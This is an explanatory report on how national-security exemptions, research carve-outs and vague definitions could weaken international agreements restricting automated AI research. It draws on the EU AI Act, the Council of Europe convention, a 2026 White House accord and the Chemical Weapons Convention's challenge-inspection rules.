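# National-security exemptions and definitional loopholes in agreements restricting AI research

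## How an agreement could restrict AI research, and where exemptions enter

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering done mostly by AI systems. Improving a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, involves proposing a change, writing the code, running an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next. With automation, models take over these steps until people mainly set the goals and check the results. The companies that build the most capable systems are openly working towards this. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, wrote that humans remained important in the process but that the balance would probably shift substantially towards AI within several years.

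Some researchers want states to limit such work by international agreement. Their main fear is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Automation adds to this fear because skilled researchers are scarce, while AI systems, as Scher notes, are trivial to copy. Scher puts the number of people who matter at the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists other dangers that might concern governments, including engineered pandemics, a failure of military deterrence and rising unemployment. A halt would also mean forgoing any good the next systems might do, which is why, as Finke observes, most proposals include some way of ending the restrictions.

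Whether rival powers would sign depends largely on what they think being first would bring them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the United States and China could both gain from limited monitoring if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that does expect this, and thinks it is ahead, has little reason to accept monitoring.

### What an agreement would regulate

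Progress in AI depends on computing, data and algorithms (the methods by which a system learns). Most attention has gone to computing, since large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Two units recur in the proposals. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a total in FLOP measures how much computing went into a training run, the long calculation that produces a model. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An H100 performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training, so eight of them at full speed would reach 10^21 FLOP in about a day and a half.

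Finke takes a cap on training computation as the working assumption, but says it would not pause AI development even if set below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving results. Scher concludes that an agreement would therefore have to cover research as well. The model for this is a 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, which combines controls on chips with limits on "restricted research", which is either monitored ("controlled") or forbidden ("banned"). Restricted research could include work on frontier capabilities, possibly the design of better AI chips, and work that would weaken the agreement's checks, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites.

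An agreement could apply at several levels. A rule on chips would require states to report what hardware they have and where it is. A rule on training runs would require developers to keep each model below some limit. A rule on research would go further and prohibit certain experiments, whether run by a person or a program.

### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement restricts AI research. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It aims to ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no limit on computing or research. It had not taken effect when the Hungarian outlet Portfolio examined it in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention needs five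 ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. As of September 2026, only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Portfolio notes that a state that has only signed a treaty must still refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, but letting machines do AI research would not by itself defeat a human-rights convention.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the two governments' text reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). On 20 November President Trump announced that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had said what these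 would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which concern the use of AI in war and not research, ended with an undertaking to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The countries did not commit to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In the United States, six technology companies have signed a White House accord on AI, but its deadlines concern outside auditors, board committees and internal controls, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*.

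Everything about how a research agreement would work is therefore design on paper, or inference from treaties on other subjects.

### How inspectors would check compliance

Signatories would not simply trust one another, so the designs begin with declarations. A declared facility is a site that a state has reported to the inspecting body and opened to routine inspection. In Scher's scheme, organisations likely to conduct restricted research, such as today's leading AI companies, would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Inspectors could then work inside them full-time, as resident inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Automated tools could screen an organisation's code and its models' responses to users for signs of forbidden work, and pass only suspicious findings to a person.

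The main tool for monitoring the computers is the attested log, a record of what the machines ran, which the hardware signs so that later changes can be detected. Daley describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a set amount of computing on "covered" chips. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to produce tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would receive these in a narrow, agreed form and compare them with chip inventories. If the figures did not match, it would ask for managed access, an inspection in which the host may shield its secrets but must still try to resolve the suspicion. The hardware could, in principle, attest to how it was used without disclosing the details of the training process.

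Suppose a state has two declared data centres and a third, run by its defence ministry, that the agreement exempts from inspection. At the declared sites, the chips sign a record of every job, showing which program ran, on how many chips and for how long. The inspectors verify the signatures, check the total hours against the inventory, and find that the records are consistent and no job exceeded the limit. They now have good evidence of what those machines did, but they have learned nothing about the defence ministry's site, even though nobody has deceived them. The records also don't show why a job was run. If one entry shows that a model wrote and tested ten thousand variants of a training program in a week, the inspectors can't tell from the log whether the aim was a safer model or a stronger one.

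Automating AI research makes this gap more serious. Scher stresses that checks on chip use work only on monitored chips, and that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to cover nearly all relevant clusters to be confident. A secret project needs both scarce experts and computing until AI systems can do the research, after which it needs only computing. Scher is concerned with secret data centres, but the same reasoning applies to a site that is known and exempt. With a capable model and a modest cluster, the defence ministry's building in the example could house a complete research programme.

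Governments still have a real reason to ask for such exemptions. Drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Daley argues that access that reassures a rival can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. Daley adds that better analysis makes this worse, because the tools that help an inspector spot a violation also help the inspector's government infer everything else. If so, pressure for exemptions should grow as monitoring improves, although Daley discusses disclosure in general and does not test that prediction.

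### Excluded places, permitted purposes, contested definitions

A state that wants to continue restricted work while staying within the agreement has broadly three routes.

An agreement can exclude a place where the restricted activity may then continue. Daley uses the 1963 nuclear test ban as the arms-control precedent. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union had offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests. Both powers went on testing underground without breaking the treaty.

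A national-security exemption, a clause that takes military, defence or intelligence activity out of an agreement, often has a similar effect, but its wording matters. Some clauses lift the rules themselves, which makes the work lawful. Others lift only the inspections. A state may then lawfully keep inspectors out, but forbidden research at the site is still a breach, even though routine inspection will never uncover it.

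A state can also rely on a permitted purpose. Suppose an agreement bans research that makes models more capable but has a carve-out, a clause permitting a named activity, for research that makes them safer. A laboratory has a model run thousands of experiments on how to catch its own errors. Catching its errors makes the model safer, but also better at nearly everything else, including AI research. The laboratory classifies the project as safety research, perhaps sincerely.

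The remaining route is a definitional loophole, a gap that lets an activity escape a rule because the rule's terms, on some reading, do not cover it. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI already has one, although it deals with the use of AI rather than research and nobody has presented it as a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer, in a single sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second phrase is much narrower than the first. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (TechRadar) notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, either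 side could let software launch a small strike and maintain that it had complied.

Concealment differs legally from exemption, though a secret data centre and an exempt one look much alike to inspectors because neither sends in any logs. Scher's example of concealment is a covert national project, a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, in data centres that the inspecting body may not know exist. If a state had to declare the secret site, hiding it was already a breach, and a whistleblower or an intelligence service that exposes the site gives the other parties grounds to act. In Daley's reference case, the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Revealing that an exempt site is doing exempt work gives them no such grounds, because they accepted that work when they signed.

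Many treaties also allow withdrawal, but it gives the other parties warning. Finke suggests a four-month notice period for an AI agreement, partly because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about that long to build, so the remaining parties could respond to a newcomer. A state that uses an exemption gives no notice and remains a member.

### Lists, thresholds and purpose tests

How wide these routes are depends on how the drafters write the rule, and they have three basic techniques.

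A rule that lists what it covers is easy to apply, but it misses anything nobody had thought of when the parties wrote the list. Scher compares two kinds of list for controlling which models a chip may run. A blocklist lets operators run anything except the named models, so a capable new model is lawful until someone adds it. An allowlist permits only approved models. Scher leans towards the allowlist because it is so hard to rule out that a given model could do restricted research. But approving a model raises the same difficulty, since the available methods for removing that ability, or for showing that it is absent, are not yet robust.

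A numerical threshold limits a quantity, such as the number of FLOP used in a training run. Its main advantage is that inspectors can check it against a log, but developers can arrange their work to stay under it. A more basic problem for restricting research is that much of the important work uses little compute. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. That is more hardware than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. A threshold low enough to cover such experiments would also cover a great deal of harmless computing.

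Scher also reports a counter-argument. Practitioners say that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at scale, and a study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations changes with the size of the training run. If so, researchers would eventually need large runs to learn which ideas work, and a compute threshold would cover those runs. Public evidence does not establish how far computing power limits frontier research, and forecasts of automated research disagree on this point.

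A purpose test judges an activity by what it is for, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, so a method cannot escape the rule merely because it is new or small. Purpose is hard to verify, because power consumption and signed logs do not reveal it, and the party whose purpose is in doubt is usually the one explaining it. Scher proposes that laboratories register research plans with the inspecting body before they start, which would at least make it harder to invent a respectable motive afterwards. But Scher concedes that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, which affects honest applicants as much as dishonest ones. A team that sincerely sets out to understand why a model fails may find a way to build a stronger one.

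Drafters can combine the techniques, but this tends to move the weak point elsewhere. Scher floats a rule to prevent the development of AI systems that can automate AI research. It would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research skill. Both limits depend on definitions, since someone has to decide whether a programming textbook counts as code and whether the tests measure the skill that matters. Even if they do, a low score would not prove that a model lacks the skill because, as Scher acknowledges, nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do.

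## What existing AI laws and accords leave out

Governments have already had to decide how far AI rules should apply to defence ministries, intelligence services and laboratories. Drafters of a research agreement would probably start with the wording those governments chose and the disputes over it.

### Defence and research in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, bans a few uses of AI. It puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Most of the duties begin when a company places a system on the market, by first making it available in the Union, or puts it into service, by supplying it for first use or starting to use it itself.

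The national-security exemption in the EU AI Act is in Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces. The Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, and it does not apply to systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether the work is done by an army or a private contractor. It also covers systems used "with or without modification", so a ministry can buy an ordinary commercial product and use it only for defence without being subject to the Act.

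Much then depends on the word "exclusively". The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, guide courts but do not bind them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* covers systems with more than one use. A military system used for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily, comes under the Act, and the new user must make it comply. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply from the start, although an army may still use that system free of the Act's rules. A civilian system that an army adopts is outside the Act for as long as the army uses it for defence.

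The military and national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers "AI systems", while the research exclusions later in the article cover "AI systems or AI models". In the Act, a model is the trained core and a system is the product built around it. On a literal reading, a company that sells a bare general-purpose model to a defence ministry must still meet the Act's obligations for models. A government would answer that the opening sentence of Article 2(3), on member states' powers, already settles the matter for national security.

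For AI research, the exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the EU AI Act matter more, and neither requires a connection with defence. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its release. Other EU law still applies to that work, and the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, meaning outside the laboratory.

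Suppose a company trains a strong model, releases nothing for a year, and uses the model to write and test candidates for its successor. Article 2(8) excludes the work on the successor because it is development before release. The status of the model doing the work is less clear. The company might argue that the model exists only for scientific research and is therefore excluded by Article 2(6), but Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately, which suggests that the legislators did not regard all corporate development as science. Recital 97 could be used to argue either way. It exempts a company's own model from the duties on models when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it also states that models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, should always be subject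 to the relevant duties.

The Act imposes one duty that can begin before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will meet the condition for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training. The Commission would then know that the model exists, but would have no power under the Act to forbid the experiments the model runs.

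### The argument over national security

The Commission's 2021 draft had a narrower exclusion, covering only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). The member states, negotiating in the Council under Slovenia's presidency, then began to add national security to the exclusion. In response, ECNL (the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law), a campaigning organisation, proposed an amendment. The European Parliament's 2023 text kept to the military exclusion, but the governments got most of what they wanted in the final talks. France pressed hardest, according to accounts of ambassadors' meetings that the journalists' consortium Investigate Europe published in January 2025.

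The governments base their legal argument on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". If the Union has no power in this area, the exemption only restates an existing limit. Recital 24 cites this article and, for military matters, the separate rules for the common defence policy. It also cites the operational needs of security services, a practical argument that does not depend on the treaty.

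Critics respond by citing two judgments that the EU's Court of Justice gave in October 2020. In *Privacy International*, the British government had ordered telecoms companies to hand over traffic and location data in bulk to its intelligence agencies, and argued that Article 4(2) put the order outside EU law. The court held that the mere aim of protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable", and that EU privacy law governed the order because it obliged companies to process data. *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned French and Belgian rules, applied the same principle. The court did accept that the privacy directive in question does not apply when a state's own services collect data directly, without imposing duties on companies.

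Who did the work was therefore central to the court's reasoning, but Article 2(3) of the AI Act makes it irrelevant. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the exception contravenes this case law. Defenders can reasonably reply that the court was interpreting a privacy directive that already governed telecoms companies, and that nothing in its rulings obliges the Union to regulate every subject it could. But that directive also had a clause excluding state security, and the court read it narrowly. Until a case arrives, nobody can say with confidence how the court would read the AI Act's stronger wording.

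Verfassungsblog names two other limits on the exemption. Other laws may still apply to the activity, and the line between national security and public security is difficult to draw. The line matters because the Act covers ordinary policing, subject to special rules. If one agency uses the same face-matching software against terrorists and against car thieves, the first use may be exempt while the second is not. In *La Quadrature du Net* the court tied national security to the essential functions of the state and to threats that could seriously destabilise a country. That definition would exclude car theft, although the agency would be the first to decide which category a use falls into, usually in secret.

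### The Council of Europe's convention

The EU has a court that can narrow an exemption. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence leaves its parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so the reach of its exemptions depends more on the wording. The convention binds states most firmly where public authorities use AI or companies act on their behalf. For other private activity, a state may either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects this treatment of public and private actors with the treaty's negotiation in the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU.

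The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius has three exclusions, each with a different legal effect. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption comes "with the understanding that" the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions and processes. Article 3(4) has no such condition and gives parties no choice, since matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. In its proposal that the EU join, the European Commission (2025) attributed the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which has kept defence out of the organisation's work since 1949.

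Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion is slightly narrower than the EU's equivalent. The convention would cover a laboratory that tests a persuasion system on unwitting voters, whatever it called the experiment. It would almost certainly not cover a laboratory where models rewrite their own training code without affecting anyone outside. Parties must still exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks, including those that have arisen in research.

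Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the official explanatory report, it applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the activity. "Blanket" is slightly too strong, because the activity must still comply with international law, but this condition adds little in practice because states already have human-rights obligations under other treaties. The exemption removes the AI-specific requirements, such as the convention's duties to assess risks and document systems, and the oversight that goes with them.

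ECNL (2023) had made a more basic objection before the text was final. Under existing human-rights treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict a right on national-security grounds, but it must show that each restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Under an exemption from scope, the state has to justify only its claim that national security is involved. Drafters of a research agreement would face the same choice. They could let a state request relief from a particular rule at a particular site, with reasons, or they could exempt the whole defence sector without requiring reasons.

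### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 has no national-security exemption. It needs none, because its four commitments apply to companies and not to the government. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (Western Journal, 2026) quotes the scope as "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. A model that a military laboratory trained for itself would be outside the accord.

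The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the one-page document, and nothing in that text distinguishes defence customers from others. On its ordinary meaning, a signatory such as OpenAI should therefore monitor a model that it trains for the Pentagon as it would any other frontier model. The promise about hacking is narrower, because companies undertake only that their models will not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". If an intelligence agency orders a break-in and the model carries it out, the hacking was intended and the company has not broken its promise.

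The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor. A company could add the ability to do AI research, but the text does not mention it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single testing method. The quoted text does not define "frontier models". The accord also has no procedure for giving auditors the security clearance they would need to examine classified work.

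The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The article also reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, a large supplier of software to the American military, attended the meeting without signing. The president called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In the opinion column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) objects that the accord does not regulate autonomous weapons, whether drones or software that launches cyberattacks, and the accord's text supports this point.

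### Military AI at A Coruña and Shenzhen

Governments have discussed military AI directly in 2026, with limited results. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February, 35 of the 85 states present signed a declaration on responsible military use, but the United States and China did not. Reuters reported that the signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and favoured sharing information about their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security".

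That last phrase limits only disclosure. A signatory that let a weapon operate with nobody responsible for it would still depart from the declaration, though the declaration is not binding and the consequences would be political at most. The phrase would be far more harmful in a research agreement, where the main evidence of each side's compliance is the information it provides.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November is harder to analyse because the two governments have published no common wording. The American version comes from Bessent's television interview, in which, The Straits Times reported, he used a third phrase besides the two already compared: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This wording covers only the launch, so a commander could approve an operation and leave every later decision, including the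 choice of targets, to software.

Beijing's account does not mention military AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This may well include weapons, but Xinhua reported it as Xi's own position, not as a joint commitment. The Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Bessent's claim did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

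TechRadar observed that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Bessent also insisted that it had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI. If both sides see it that way, it leaves military research unrestricted, since a military that keeps a person in the loop during operations can still automate the laboratory that designs its next system.

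### California and New York

American states have come closer than the federal government to regulating developers before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use of their models. Automated AI research would be an internal use, and neither the White House accord nor the Council of Europe's convention has a comparable reporting duty.

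The California law has three provisions that bear on national security. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect the national security of the United States, though it must describe the character of what it removed and keep the full version for five years. Redaction is by far the mildest of the three, because the developer's duty remains and the state can still learn that something is missing. The contract clause could remove the duty itself, and the developer and a federal agency would write that contract themselves.

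California's law does not exempt universities by name, but they hardly need an exemption, since few if any could pay for a run of 10^26 operations, the law's threshold. The small experiments that Scher describes use around 10^21 FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of that threshold, and the law counts the computing behind each model separately.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely after amendments in 2026, but it expressly exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are engaging in academic research. In a joint project where a company pays for the computers, a professor supervises the experiments and both keep the results, the university's part is arguably academic and the company's is not, even though both may be working on the same model. A company's own researchers get no such exemption, however academic their work.

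### A defence model that goes on sale

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue has signed the White House accord. Under a Pentagon contract, it uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model to write and test control software for drones.

The EU's AI Act does not apply during training, because the company has released nothing and the work is development for defence. The Council of Europe's convention is not yet in force, and Article 3(4) would exclude the project even if it were. The accord's ordinary wording covers the project, but the accord is not legally binding. California's law applies because the company began a training run above the threshold, but the company may omit secret details from its published framework and is exempt from any duty that strictly conflicts with the Pentagon contract.

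The company then delivers the model, and the Pentagon starts using it. California requires a public report when a developer makes a new frontier model available to a third party, which on a natural reading includes a government customer. If the contract forbids publication, it overrides that requirement. If an allied army in Europe also starts using the drone software, and uses it only for defence, Article 2(3) keeps that system outside the AI Act.

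Meanwhile the company's engineers notice that the model is good at improving language models, and they set it to work on the company's next one. This is no longer defence work, so the defence exemptions do not apply. The EU's Act still has little effect, because the company is doing the research before release and in California. California's law is the only binding text among these with a duty aimed at the activity, but it requires the company only to send the state a summary of any risk assessment it has made, not to stop.

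A year later the company offers the original model to European businesses, and its military origin no longer exempts it. Training the model took twenty times the computing at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission if it hasn't already, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It must also publish a summary of the training content, which could be difficult if the Pentagon supplied some of it. If a customer builds the model into software that ranks job applicants, the duties for high-risk systems will apply to that product once they take effect. The successor that the model helped to design still counts as research under Article 2(8), because the company hasn't released it.

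## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspecting secret sites without exempting them

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies to air bases as well as fertiliser plants, whereas the European Union and the Council of Europe protect military secrets by keeping defence work outside their AI rules. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and nearly every state has joined it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared facilities. A party that suspects another of a violation can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not.

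The Convention's ban depends on a chemical's intended purpose. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, protective research and law enforcement. The analysis also reads "jurisdiction or control" as covering military bases abroad and occupied territory, so a state cannot avoid the ban by moving forbidden work to a foreign base.

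Negotiators took eight years to settle how much access inspectors would have. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft in Geneva under which no government could keep inspectors out of its own facilities. Few expected Moscow to agree. When the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987, officials in Washington and London had to think seriously about what foreign inspectors might see at their most secret sites. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed longer delays and more protection for the inspected state. Under the final text, a state must accept the inspection but may hide secrets from the inspectors.

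### From the request to the gate

Article IX of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives each party the right to demand an inspection of any facility or location under another party's jurisdiction or control, but only to resolve a question about compliance. Parties should first try to settle doubts by consultation whenever possible, but a state that skips this step keeps its right to an inspection.

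The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-state Executive Council at the same time. It must name the site and the provision it thinks the other state may have broken, and give the information behind its concern, but it does not have to prove anything.

The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, and abstentions don't count towards the 31, so eleven are enough to let the inspection proceed. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, an inspection instead needs 30 positive votes out of 51 to go ahead. For an AI agreement, the choice between these rules could matter more than the wording of any exemption, because a suspected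 great power can usually find friendly governments that will abstain but may struggle to find 31 that will vote to protect it.

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. The Director-General must give the host at least 12 hours' notice of the site to be inspected before the team lands at the point of entry, usually an airport. Most later deadlines are counted from the landing.

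The accuser draws a perimeter around the site, at least ten metres outside any building. If the host objects, it has 24 hours after the inspectors land to propose another, which must enclose all of the original and should normally stay close to it. The host can therefore keep the inspectors further from a building for a time by enlarging the area, but it cannot exclude the building. Within 36 hours of landing, the host must bring the inspectors to one perimeter or the other. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors arrive there, the host's perimeter becomes final. In every case, the host must give access inside the accuser's original perimeter within 108 hours of the landing.

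These delays would defeat the inspection if trucks could empty the site in the meantime. From the twelfth hour the host must record every vehicle that leaves, and once the inspectors reach the perimeter they keep their own logs, photographs and video. They may examine departing vehicles, subject to the host's right to protect secrets, and may take air, soil and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. But they may not search departing staff or their private cars. This gap is tolerable for chemical weapons because a production line does not fit in a car. It would be unsafe in an agreement on AI research, because an employee could carry a trained model out on a portable drive.

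The deadlines are shorter for declared sites. The inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and at most declared sites the briefing before access may last no more than three hours. An inspection of any site lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

### What the host may hide

Paragraph 38 of Part X requires the host to provide access within the perimeter, but the host and the inspectors negotiate the extent of access to each place. This is called managed access, and paragraph 48 lists measures the host may take. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and turn off instruments that display data. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's three lists, the Schedules, or their breakdown products. It may ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead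 of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

Several duties limit these rights. Under paragraph 41, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may take measures necessary to protect national security, but may not use that right to conceal a breach. If the host gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means. Under paragraph 49, it must also try to show that each object, building, container or vehicle it has kept covered or closed has nothing to do with the alleged breach, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

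Inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable, and may neither seek nor record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation.

Managed access does not amount to an exemption, mainly because a state that claims secrecy under Part X must supply evidence of another kind. A state that relies on the defence exemption in the EU's AI Act has no such obligation.

This protection has a weak point, because the host only has to make "every reasonable effort," which it might honestly do without removing the doubt about its compliance. The annex has no procedure for forcing entry. The remedy is political and comes later. The inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, and the Council then considers whether a breach has occurred. It can refer the matter to the full conference of member states, which can suspend a state's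 rights under the convention, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations. The Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, may ask whether it should pay some of the costs.

### An air base with one secret building

Suppose a state suspects that a neighbouring country's air force is filling shells with nerve agent at an air base. A fenced compound on the base holds 60 storage bunkers and a windowless building, where engineers are in fact testing equipment to jam enemy radar. The state that suspects a violation wants inspectors to enter the compound.

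If a state's request for a challenge inspection reaches The Hague at 8 a.m. on Monday, the Director-General must acknowledge it by 9 a.m., and the Executive Council has until 8 p.m. to stop it. Stopping it takes 31 votes, so if only 20 members vote against the inspection, it goes ahead. At 8 p.m. the Director-General tells the host state which site the team will visit, and the team lands at 8 a.m. on Tuesday.

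The host need not start recording departing vehicles until 8 p.m. on Tuesday, 24 hours after it learned the location, so lorries could leave the compound before then without appearing in any log. The neighbour's satellites might see them, and traces of nerve agent might remain in the bunkers, but the annex does not cover that first day.

On Wednesday at 8 a.m., the deadline for doing so, the host rejects the proposed perimeter and offers the outer fence of the base instead. It must bring the inspectors to that fence by 8 p.m. They take over monitoring the gates and begin collecting air and soil samples while the two sides keep arguing about the perimeter. The host must open the compound by 8 p.m. on Saturday, 108 hours after the inspectors landed and five days after it learned the location.

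Some of the ordinary munitions in the bunkers are secret, so the host proposes inspecting a random selection, and the two sides settle on 12 of the 60 bunkers. If six bunkers held chemical shells, a random choice of 12 would include at least one of them about 75% of the time. If only one did, the chance would fall to 20%. The inspectors therefore have good reason to argue for a larger number, and to watch for movement between bunkers after they announce their choice.

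The engineers at the windowless building cover the jamming equipment and log off the computers, then admit a single inspector. The inspector looks for what a filling plant needs, such as strong ventilation, air scrubbers, sealed work areas and decontamination showers, and wipes surfaces for samples. The analyst's instrument shows only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. The host refuses entry to one small room but opens the door, showing covered racks, a desk and no pipework, and offers a sample of the air inside. By 8 a.m. the following Wednesday, the 84 hours have run out. The report describes the refusal and what the host offered instead, and the Council can judge whether that was enough.

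The host kept its secret because the evidence of a chemical weapon is physically separate from the design of a radar jammer. In AI research, the evidence of a violation and the host's secrets are much closer together. If inspectors searched the same building for forbidden AI experiments, a covered rack and a logged-off computer would hide what they had come to check. A research agreement that borrowed paragraph 48 unchanged would therefore give the host an exemption in practice. Inspectors would need a counterpart to the restricted chemical test, such as a program that uses signed records from the chips to answer a few agreed questions and reveals nothing else. The random choice of bunkers would be easier to adapt, since inspectors could select chips or time periods at random.

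### What the trial inspections found

Governments rehearsed such inspections before they accepted the rules. Britain began practice challenge inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. Officials playing the foreign inspectors arrived with a suspicion, and the site's staff had to show that it was unfounded without revealing the site's secrets. Britain and Germany also ran two joint trials and reported on them early in 1991.

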